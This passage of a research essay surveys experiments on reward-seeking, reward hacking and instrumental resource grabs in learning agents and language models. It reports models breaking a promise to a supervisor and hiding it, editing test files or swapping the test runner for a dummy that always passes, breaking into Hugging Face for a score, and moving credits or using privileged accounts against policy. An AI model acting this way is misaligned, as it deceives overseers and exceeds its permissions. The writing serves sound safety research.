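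Wiewiora (2011) proves that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts with value estimates based on the potential. The potential therefore acts like an initial belief about where each state leads. Experience can correct that belief, but it can't correct a reward for the means in the same way, because the agent actually receives that reward each time.

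### What several objectives might change

The three-state example has only one objective, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for most real learned rewards. We can still infer from their formula how several objectives might affect the reward a proxy gives to a shared means.

Suppose the means is non-rival, as knowledge is, and one visit to the instrumental goal serves five objectives worth 20 points each, so that M is 100. With a wait of 100 steps, the instrumental goal's value above the common state rises from 18.6 to 97.1 points. The conflation needed to trap the agent falls from 6.1% to 2.0%. At 10% conflation, the goal's recorded reward rises from about 1 point to 8.8. At 22%, the recorded reward is 20.6, more than any single objective is truly worth. Under the proxy, the means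 is then a separate objective that outweighs each of the others, and it remains one even if the company cancels them all.

Adding objectives does not change the recorded reward for a rival means if each visit can serve only one of them, because M is still 20. More objectives can also protect the agent by giving it more frequent chances to earn true reward. If having ten objectives shortens the average wait from 100 steps to 10 while M stays at 20, the degree of conflation needed to trap the agent rises from 6.1% to about 17%. Several objectives therefore make the error worse when they raise the value of each visit to the means, and less harmful when they shorten the wait between rewards.

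Observing behaviour across several objectives could also help a learner tell means from ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two earlier studies in which combining someone's behaviour from several tasks made their goals less ambiguous. If the manager wants the agent to read the accounts for the budget but not for a task where they are no help, reading is probably a means. But the accounts help with all five of the company's current tasks, so she will want the agent to read them each time, just as she would if she valued reading for its own sake. The learner needs to see what she chooses in tasks where the accounts are useless, and the more widely useful a means is, the fewer such tasks there are.

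## Experiments with reusable sub-policies in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Designers of learning agents sometimes deliberately reward a means to an end. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, an agent learns several short behaviours, such as walking to a door, and also learns when to use each one. Walking to the door may have its own reward, while the part of the agent that chooses among behaviours gets reward only for the task. Researchers can measure each behaviour's budget share directly by counting how often the agent chooses it.

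Such a behaviour is most often called an *option*, a term Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) define an option by three parts: a starting set of states where the agent may begin it, an internal policy that chooses the agent's moves while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability that it ends in each state. A higher policy picks an option, lets it run until it stops, then picks again. For an option that takes the agent to the east door of a room, the starting set is the room, the internal policy heads for the door, and the probability of stopping is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere.

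### Why doorways make good subgoals

The standard test for these methods is a grid of four rooms arranged in a square, with a doorway between each pair of neighbouring rooms. Suppose each room has 25 cells and each doorway is in the middle of its wall. Excluding the doorways, the grid has 100 cells and 4,950 pairs of cells. We can count how many of these pairs have a shortest route through a given doorway.

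The doorway joins two rooms, and every shortest route between a cell in one and a cell in the other goes through it. There are 625 such pairs of cells. Another 1,250 pairs lie in diagonally opposite rooms, and a route between them can go either way round, so on average half of them, or 625, use the doorway. That makes 1,250 pairs in all, a quarter of the total. A cell at one of the four corners of the grid lies on the shortest routes of the equivalent of fewer than three pairs (if a pair has several shortest routes, each counts as a fraction).

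This count is called *betweenness*, and Şimşek and Barto proposed in 2008 that agents use it to find subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues describe several other methods that pick out doorways. Some find the narrowest place to cut the map in two. Another finds states that are common in successful runs and rare in failed ones. Stolle and Precup adapted this last method in 2002 to find states that an agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks.

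The plain count doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so a doorway scores 1,250 even if all the goals are in the room where the agent starts. Şimşek and Barto therefore weight each pair of cells by the reward the agent can expect on the way from one to the other. If only journeys within a room bring reward, the doorway's score falls to zero, as it would in the weighted sum over objectives.

Once a method has found a doorway, it typically trains an option with a reward for arriving there, which makes the doorway an end within that option. But the option stops on arrival, and the higher-level policy earns no reward for choosing the option unless it helps with the task. This avoids the problem in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, where the agent could keep collecting reward at the instrumental goal forever.

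A doorway can be a poor place to make an agent stop and choose, even if it is on many routes. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained a simulated robot to cross four rooms. In one version, the robot learned when to end its options, and in another, its options ended only at the doorways and the goal. The version with fixed stopping points needed about 350,000 training steps instead of 164,000, and its routes were 43 moves long instead of 32. Johnson and Weitzenfeld think the fixed points hindered exploration, because these agents explore largely by switching between options. They ran each version only five times, but both differences were statistically significant.

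### Two ways for options to collapse

*Option-critic*, a method that Bacon, Harb and Precup published in 2017, learns the internal policies, stopping rules and values of the options together, from the task reward alone and without a list of subgoals. If a widely useful option tends to dominate the others, that should be visible in experiments with this method. One option often does dominate, but the reasons may have little to do with how useful it is.

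Option-critic agents tend to degenerate into ordinary agents with no hierarchy. Either every option stops after a single step, so the higher policy is choosing individual moves, or one option runs for the whole episode. The task reward doesn't prevent this, because an agent can solve any of these tasks with single moves or with one policy that covers every state.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, trace the first kind of collapse to the way the stopping rule learns. At each step, the method compares the estimated value of the current option with that of the best option available. If the current option is worth 9.8 and the best is worth 10, the difference of −0.2 raises the probability of stopping. If the current option is the best, the difference is zero and the probability stays the same. Since the difference can't be positive, the probability never falls, and it drifts towards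 1.

*Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) gives an example of the second kind. The agent had four options for reaching a goal in the four-room grid. It used one 88% of the time and another 12%, and never used the other two. But averaged over ten runs with different goals, each option was used about 25% of the time, because different options dominated in different runs. The options start out interchangeable, so early luck may decide which one dominates, as it did in Geodesic's simulations.

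### Charging the agent for switching

A common remedy is to penalize the agent for stopping an option. Adding a penalty of 0.5 to the difference of −0.2 makes it +0.3, which lowers the probability of stopping. But if the options' values never differ by more than 0.5, the agent has no reason to stop the first option it picks, so the penalty replaces one kind of collapse with the other.

Johnson and Weitzenfeld raised the charge in steps from 0 to 0.10, with five runs at each level. These are some of their averages:

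| Charge | Length of an option, in steps | Shortest route found | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 31.4 | 92,000 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 113,000 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 240,000 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 500,000 (the limit) |
| 0.10 | 33.4 | 41.8 | 500,000 (the limit) |

At a penalty of 0.08, the agent took a much longer route, and one option covered most of it. The agent learned fastest with no penalty, when its options had shrunk to single moves. But when Johnson and Weitzenfeld forced every option to stop after one step in a separate experiment, the agent took 173,000 steps to learn, compared with 118,000 for an agent with a learned stopping rule. Their results therefore don't settle whether longer options help.

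Chunduru and Precup instead gave each option a learned mask that limits which parts of the observation it can use, and trained the masks to differ from one another. In their example, the four options' shares became 20%, 34%, 8% and 38%. These shares are more balanced partly because the training objective rewards the options for being different. With eight options, the method sometimes spread them too thinly, and some runs didn't finish learning in the time allowed.

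Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, propose a switching charge that adapts to the situation. It equals the current option's value minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. If the current option is worth 10 and the next best is worth 7, the charge is 3. If the goal then moves and the current option's value falls to 6, the charge drops to zero. The agent has to learn the charge separately from the task, because a charge can only reduce total reward, so an agent that set its own to maximise reward would choose zero.

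Over ten runs in the four-room grid, agents with the adaptive charge reached the goal in 19 steps on average, compared with 27 for agents with no charge. Their options lasted about three steps. A rival method, in which the charge depends on how long the option has been running, produced longer options, at 27 steps, but its agents took 69 steps to reach the goal.

The adaptive charge makes an option's persistence depend on its derived weight, so it should help most when an option stops being useful. Ammoura and colleagues tested this in Pinball, a game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target. They moved the target after 250 episodes and let the agents keep learning. In the next ten episodes, agents with the adaptive charge succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed charge. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27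 and 38 percentage points respectively. The adaptive charge also depends on learned values, which Ammoura and colleagues warn may be out of date for a while after a change. This kind of lag can also mislead a removal test.

### Reusing options on a new task

An option that helps with many goals should still be useful when the goal changes. Chunduru and Precup trained agents on the four-room grid for 30,000 episodes, then either moved the goal to a random place or blocked a doorway. They froze the main body of each agent's network and retrained only the output layers and any masks.

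Agents with masks lost less performance after the change and recovered faster. In Chunduru and Precup's detailed example, each of the masked agent's options continued to work in roughly the same part of the grid. The ordinary option-critic agent relearned its options almost completely, and several of its runs never adapted when a doorway was blocked. Chunduru and Precup suggest that this is because an agent with separate options may need to change only one of them, while an agent whose options have collapsed may have to relearn its whole policy.

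This is good evidence that options can be reused, but not that an option becomes dominant because it serves many tasks. The agents learned their options on one task, and Chunduru and Precup leave learning across a range of tasks to future work. They also map where each option was used after the change, but don't report its share of the steps.

### Why adding options helped

In the original work on option-critic, agents with more options reached the goal faster. Liu and Jing attribute this to the original learning settings rather than to the value of the extra options. In those settings, an option learns so abruptly that one result slightly better than expected can make it settle on one move in a state. With four possible moves, an advantage of 0.008 raises the probability of the move just tried from 25% to 71%, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it above 99.9%. The option then almost never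 tries another move in that state, so it can't discover a mistake. Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*.

To test the explanation, they trained agents on a four-room grid with a reward only at the goal. After 500 episodes they made two copies of each agent. One continued as before, and the other made a random move 10% of the time. After another 500 episodes, they froze both copies and turned off the random moves. They then calculated exactly how many steps each copy would need on average, with a limit of 1,000, instead of running test episodes. They repeated this with 350 random seeds, using the same seed for both copies each time. The results below are averages over five versions of the grid with different amounts of random disturbance.

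| Number of options | Expected steps without random moves in training | Expected steps with them | Seeds that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 of 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 of 350 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 of 350 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 of 350 |

A single option that had been allowed to explore did about as well as eight that had not. Once the options could explore, adding more of them made the results slightly worse.

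In a second set of runs, the agent lost 1 point per step, which let Liu and Jing check exactly where an option's preferred move would fail to bring the agent closer to the goal. In one version of the grid, where the agent often jumped to a random cell, a typical option failed in 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of cells where every option failed dropped from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. The extra options were no better than the first, but they failed in different cells, so at least one usually worked.

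The higher policy often chose an option that failed when another would have worked. With eight options, this happened in 43% of cells. In another 4% no option worked, so its choice was wrong in about 47% of cells, compared with 59% for a random choice. The higher policy was therefore only moderately good at telling which options were worth using, and a count of its choices would be a poor guide to their worth.

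Longer options did not explain the improvement either. When Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after one step, going from one option to eight still cut the expected number of steps from 963 to 122 in the runs with a penalty for each step. With learned stopping rules, the expected number fell from 962 to 117.

These numbers come from a small grid with one fixed goal and unusually abrupt learning. But Liu and Jing found the same problem when neural networks steered an agent through a continuous version of the rooms, including in one version with much gentler settings. With a single option and the basic method, these agents took almost the full 1,000 steps. Two ways of adding exploration reduced this to between 156 and 299 steps.

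### A useful option with a very large share

A large share can also be a sign of good planning. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, trained agents for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a game in which a character explores a dungeon full of monsters. One option earned reward for gaining points and another for regaining health. The higher policy earned reward only for points.

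At the lowest experience level, the higher policy chose the health option 96% of the time. It chose that option less often as the character grew stronger, and more often when the character's health was low. Henaff and colleagues watched some of the runs and found that, under the health option, the agent still fought monsters that attacked it but didn't look for others. This kept it near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are weaker, until it was ready to go deeper. Good human players play similarly. The agent also scored higher than agents without options.

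Early on, the agent nearly always chooses the health option, as a means to scoring later. (The 96% is a share of choices, and a choice can last up to 128 steps, so the share of steps may differ.) Henaff and colleagues also trained an agent without options on a mixture of the two rewards. It did no better than one trained on points alone, perhaps because the health reward discouraged it from fighting and exploring. With options, the health reward shaped only the health option, and the higher policy could stop choosing that option when points were easier to get.

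An option's share also depends on which other options are available. In two simpler games, Henaff and colleagues gave the agent four extra copies of each useful option, and its performance hardly changed. If the NetHack agent had five identical health options and chose evenly among them, each would have a share of 19% instead of the single option's 96%, although health would matter just as much. Their training also rewards the higher policy for varying its choices, so even a useless option is chosen sometimes.

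### Removing the objective

None of these experiments takes away an agent's objectives and measures how often the agent still uses an option that served them. They seem ideal for such a removal test, because researchers have full control over the agent's objectives and an exact record of its choices. Chunduru and Precup come closest when they move the goal, but the agent still has a goal, and the same options may help it get there. None of the studies trains options on several tasks and then reports how often the agent uses a shared one after the tasks change.

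A removal test is informative for these agents only if they keep learning after the goal changes or receive their current goal as part of what they observe. The higher policy in NetHack chooses according to what it observes in the game, which wouldn't show that points no longer count. If training had ended, it would keep choosing the health option exactly as before. The ratio in the removal test would then be 1, but only because the agent couldn't detect the change.

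The four-room grid would suit the second kind of test. Researchers could train an agent on goals in every room, always showing it the current goal, and then give it only goals in its starting room. The doorway options would then be useless, which the agent could infer from the goal. It would still choose them by accident sometimes, so the researchers would need to compare it with a second agent trained only on goals in its starting room. Suppose the first agent chose a doorway option in 60 of every 100 decisions before the change and 25 afterwards, while the second agent did so in 10. The first agent's 15 extra choices after the change would be the evidence for independent weight.

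## Experiments that separate seeking approval from doing the task

A high score helps with every task a language model trains on, whereas a doorway option helps only with goals beyond the doorway. If a person or an automatic grader scores the company's agent on all 60 kinds of office work, skill with accounts may raise its score on 40 of them, while skill at guessing what the grader likes raises it on all 60. In the models of training described earlier, training favours strategies that help with many tasks, so approval is a strong candidate for a subgoal that comes to outweigh the objectives it serves.

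Ordinary use seldom shows whether seeking approval has come to outweigh doing the task. If the manager wants a correct budget and the grader rewards correct budgets, an agent that wants approval will hand in the same budget as an agent that wants to get it right. An experiment has to make approval conflict with the task, or with the wishes of the people who assigned it, to show which one the agent gives up.

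Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on models from OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader may be a program that scores the model in training or in a test, or a monitor that watches it in use.

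Seeking reward differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that spun around collecting points. The agent hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. Another model might notice that it could write the expected answers into its code, expect a grader to catch this, and so do the work honestly. That model seeks reward without hacking it, and behaves well as long as it expects someone to check.

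### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest test states the grader's preference in the prompt. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, and a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved late in training) answered 4. But models can recognize such tests. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it would have passed despite seeking reward. Reading a model's reasoning also misses some cases. On a set of similar tests, two o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39–42% of runs but mentioned it in only 30–32%.

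Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of memos, news articles, transcripts and academic papers, all written by a language model, that treated a false claim as true. The documents describe what someone prefers but never show an AI acting on that preference, because a model trained on such examples might just copy the behaviour.

Most of the claims concern three choices of programming style, none of which has a correct answer. A Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression, called a list comprehension, or with a longer loop. The programmer can also use single or double quotation marks, and can write code that either catches errors or stops when one occurs.

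If a model learns that graders like comprehensions and starts to use more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that users like comprehensions too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the training may have brought comprehensions to mind. In an early version of the experiment, a model assumed that two parties agreed. It wanted to please OpenAI's leadership, learned of a fictional European regulation favouring comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted them.

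The final method gives the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's solutions that use comprehensions, then

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 of 100 solutions and the second in 30, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users instead might use them in 30 and 70, a gap of −40. A model that favours comprehensions regardless of either preference might use them in 90 solutions in both cases, a gap of zero.

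When averaging over tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds.

### A rise over one training run

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released. Besides the grader and users, the documents covered OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of authorities in all three styles and both directions.

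Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and on a test that involves breaking a promise, but smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

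Later checkpoints might have learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model that favors neither users nor leadership will show no gap between them, however well it recalls what each prefers. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and several others, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

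Chance differences between training runs also seem too small to matter much. Five copies of a smaller model, trained on overlapping samples of the same documents, had rates that differed by at most 6 points. The rates would probably have differed more if the samples had been fully separate.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. They gave their model a coding task that it could finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

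| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise, used the tool, and didn't tell the user.

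The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Believing the opposite had a large effect. It made the model keep its promise in 91% of runs, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. That copy would have scored very well on a test of honesty alone.

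Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises less often than before the training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents encouraged honesty, since they discuss it at length and describe situations much like the test. This can't easily explain the gap between the copies, though, because both copies were trained on documents about honesty and only the parties' preferences were swapped. A second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

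### Models with known loyalties

Testing the method on o3 can't show whether it works, because nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please. Højmark and colleagues therefore built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and trained each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the grader's lead over users was 81 points on comprehensions.

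On the three other coding tests, the measure also worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on all three. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training in favour of users had a weaker effect. When asked directly whom it served, this version named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time. Still, its gaps had moved towards users compared with the original model's.

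A positive gap is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a model's starting preferences or small differences between the documents can produce one. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is stronger evidence, since both versions were trained on the same documents. Training on the documents also changes what it is meant to measure. In a separate set of conflicts, the three versions sided with their own authority 67–72% of the time before this training and only 37–46% afterwards, though still far more often than with anyone else.

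### Does cheating make a model seek approval?

The method also gave the expected result on two models that Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained. Redwood Research had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for passing tests on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On comprehensions, the average gap between the grader and the other authorities rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Redwood's staff had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and talked about it more openly.

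The documents never mentioned test files, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the cheating models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders as well as a few tricks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov reached nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments on the same two base models. They trained both on varied coding tasks that allowed many ways of cheating. Both models came to cheat often, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. On one set of tasks, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

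In unfamiliar settings, however, these models usually tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, they could have found the reward function in the files and exploited it. They rarely looked, though they did exploit it when they looked. Yudelson and Ivanov think a general drive for reward would have produced gains wherever a score could be gamed. They conclude that their models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them.

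The two results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish using knowledge of the grader from seeking it. Højmark's documents state what the grader rewards, and following that preference takes no more effort than typing a different quotation mark. In the maze, the model had to use some of its steps to discover what the grader rewarded. A model can therefore show an 86-point gap and still use very little of its budget to seek approval. Yudelson and Ivanov also note that their training slightly penalised long answers, which may have discouraged searching, and that nearly all their training tasks involved software.

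Meinke, a co-author of the contrastive experiments, takes a less reassuring view of current models. He cites an incident in which models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get a high score. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have derived it from the goal of getting a high score.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of o3. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 during a course called ARENA 9.0. Olmo 3 suits this test because its makers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If such training generally makes models seek reward, the later version should side with the grader more than the earlier one, but it didn't. Vigji published the code, the documents and every output so that others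 can look for the reason.

One possible reason is the training recipe. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training a good deal before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup is poor. In their own tests, models sometimes knew a planted fact when asked about it but didn't recall it while coding. vigji trained adapters (small sets of additional weights), whereas the o3 experiments changed all the model's weights. That difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because adapters produced large gaps in gpt-oss-120b.

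Olmo 3 may also have had too little of the relevant training. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1 differs from that of Olmo 3 only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentions roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. A model can hardly tailor its work to a grader without considering that there might be one, though it can suspect a test without trying to satisfy the grader. Repeating the experiment on Olmo 3.1 would directly test whether more of the same training is enough.

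The Olmo result counts against the view that any reinforcement learning with an automatic grader will noticeably increase reward-seeking. It doesn't refute the rise in o3, since a different model and a different amount of training may lead to a different outcome. The toy model of training with many tasks would also predict different outcomes for models that start out seeking reward at different rates.

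### Approval from users

A model can also seek approval from users by telling them what they want to hear, which is called *sycophancy*. The contrastive experiments give some measurements of how much users' approval counts when it conflicts with someone else's. On comprehensions, the original gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader over users by 29 points, and the version that had learned to cheat did so by 83. For Kimi, the gap between the grader and users rose from 0 to 7 points. During o3's training, the balance between users and OpenAI's leadership stayed roughly the same, while the model increasingly sided with the grader over both.

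We would expect this if a model learns to seek approval from whatever determines its reward. In training on coding tasks, that is usually an automatic grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a chat model whose reward came from human ratings may be most attentive to approval in conversation, so results from coding may understate how much such a model defers to users outside coding.

Deferring to a user about quotation marks also doesn't make an answer less accurate, and a model that does so might still correct the same user's arithmetic. To measure the more harmful kind of sycophancy, agreeing with users' mistakes, researchers could teach one copy of the model that users reward agreement with their mistakes while the grader rewards correction, and teach another copy the reverse. The share of mistakes each copy corrects would show whose approval matters more to the model, much as the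 broken promises did for the grader and the leadership.

### An end or a means

The gap shows that a model acts on the grader's preferences, but not why. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Suppose one version of the company's agent seeks high scores for their own sake and another seeks them so that the company will keep it running. Both would use the quotation marks the grader prefers and break the promise.

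A removal test would need more copies that believe the grader still scores their work but that nobody will use the scores. If the gap were 80 points when the scores matter and 20 when they don't, a quarter of the pursuit would have survived. An agent that wanted scores only to stay in service should show no gap when the scores don't matter, provided it believed what the documents said. This test may be difficult to arrange because the copies would have to remember two planted facts while they work, and models often failed to use even one.

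People who have studied o3 disagree about whether it is motivated by reward or by solving the task. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a participant recalls that many people who saw o3's reasoning thought it was motivated only by the reward for the current job, and found this less alarming. A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could, and thinks it is trying to solve the task, at least in certain kinds of coding.

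The results on style count somewhat against the second view. A program runs equally well with single or double quotation marks, so a wish to solve the task can't explain why the model preferred the grader's choice to the user's, unless the model regards a good verdict from the grader as part of solving the task.

### Giving the agent the score it wants

If an agent wants approval for its own sake, its developers could give it approval. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this to feeding people. Hunger isn't a noble motive, but good people get hungry too, and hunger leads people to steal mainly when they have no honest way to eat. Some AI preferences may be just as easy to satisfy. For example, an agent might want its developers to calculate a training update with the maximum reward, but not care whether they ever use the updated model. The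 developers could then calculate the update after every job and discard it.

Under the proposal, the agent gets nearly the maximum score for each job unless the developers catch it undermining their control. They may add a small bonus for good work. Suppose the agent would get 4 points of satisfaction from the higher score it could earn by cheating, and 1 point from doing the job properly, because it also wants to help. Without the guarantee, it cheats. If it gets the full score either way, cheating no longer has that advantage, so it does the job properly because it wants to help.

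To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the agent a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, and adjust the payment until the agent is indifferent. An agent that receives this payment for cooperating, and wants nothing more expensive, has no reason to rebel unless it is more than 99% sure of success. This threshold applies only if the agent trusts the developers to pay. If it thinks they are only 60% likely to pay, a 60% chance of success is enough to make rebellion worthwhile.

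An informal trial shows how hard it may be to learn what an agent wants. The essay's author gave Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of the proposal and offered it a donation to charity or a chance of something it preferred. The model generally denied having such preferences. The denial may be true, or the model may have made it because it thought such preferences were unwelcome. The procedure also requires a preference that developers can satisfy separately for each job. They can't run repeated trials on a wish to have the model's weights stored permanently, because storing them is a single decision.

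Redwood Research considers lost effort one of the policy's main drawbacks. An agent that keeps working after its code has failed the tests ten times may do so only for the score, and could give up early once the score is certain. Developers could test for this before adopting the policy and perhaps correct it with further training. But that training might teach the agent to care about the bonus as much as it used to care about the score, and it would then no longer be satisfied.

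The guarantee also removes only the motives it satisfies. If 90% of an agent's unwanted motivation is for scores and 10% is for power, satisfying the desire for scores still leaves the desire for power. The agent would be reluctant to risk its guaranteed scores by getting caught, but a sufficiently capable agent might not expect to get caught. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a single insatiable preference makes the whole set of preferences insatiable, and that applies here. Redwood Research accepts that the proposal wouldn't restrain a vastly superhuman AI that wasn't already aligned.

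Whether satiation works therefore depends on whether the agent wants high scores themselves or the influence they might bring, which the contrastive experiments don't settle. Developers can easily give a high score to an agent that wants scores, but an agent that wants influence would gain nothing from a high score on a discarded update. Developers who misjudge which kind of agent they have could also become too confident. They might stop investigating once they find a reward that seems to explain the agent's odd behaviour, and an agent with larger ambitions could pass off its misconduct as a harmless desire for high scores.

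## Experiments on money and other resources in language-model agents

A task usually needs a definite amount of money or computing power, so researchers can check whether an agent takes more than it needs and whether it stops when the need ends. Suppose the company's agent needs 500 credits to keep a web service running. If it takes 500 and stops, it is treating the credits as a means. If it takes 5,000, it may be pursuing credits for their own sake, or it may be saving for later tasks, which the growth model shows can be sensible.

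### What the tests count as pursuit

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests only what a model writes. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as pursuit. None of the six categories is about money, and a response can count as pursuit even if the model obtains nothing.

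In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through training. Its rate of pursuing instrumental goals was 25% after it learned from example answers and 38% after it learned from comparisons between answers. The rate peaked at 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 12% by the end. This counts against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always increases the rate.

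The exact rates are uncertain, however. At the peak, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses, little better than chance, compared with 88% at the end. The tests also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions of the model reasoned longer, more of their responses may have been cut off before reaching a decision.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) recorded what agents did rather than what they wrote. The study put ten models into small simulated workplaces with files, tools and policy documents. Each of the seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut, and a program inspects the simulated system afterwards to check whether the agent took the shortcut.

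Three of the tasks involve resources. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget, and the agent could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent could submit a computing job through a privileged account it hasn't been assigned. In the third, it could make an audit pass by transferring tokens into a restricted reserve. The other four involve shutdown and maintenance controls, or secret notes for later sessions.

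### A shortcut that helps and one that doesn't

Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate depended strongly on the conditions, each of which covered 210 runs:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
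| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Policy is vague, official route works | 14 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, which is useful | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, which is useless | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route can't succeed | 37 |

The two conditions in which policy permits the shortcut differ only in whether it helps with the task, so comparing them serves as a removal test. Agents pursued the shortcut in 17 runs when it helped and in 1 when it didn't, about 6% as many. This suggests that nearly all of the shortcut's weight came from the task.

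There are so few cases that the true ratio could be several times higher, and the counts combine all seven tasks, including some that aren't about resources. The agents in the "useless" condition had also never benefited from the shortcut during the run, so the comparison shows that agents rarely start pursuing a useless means, but not that they would give up one they had relied on.

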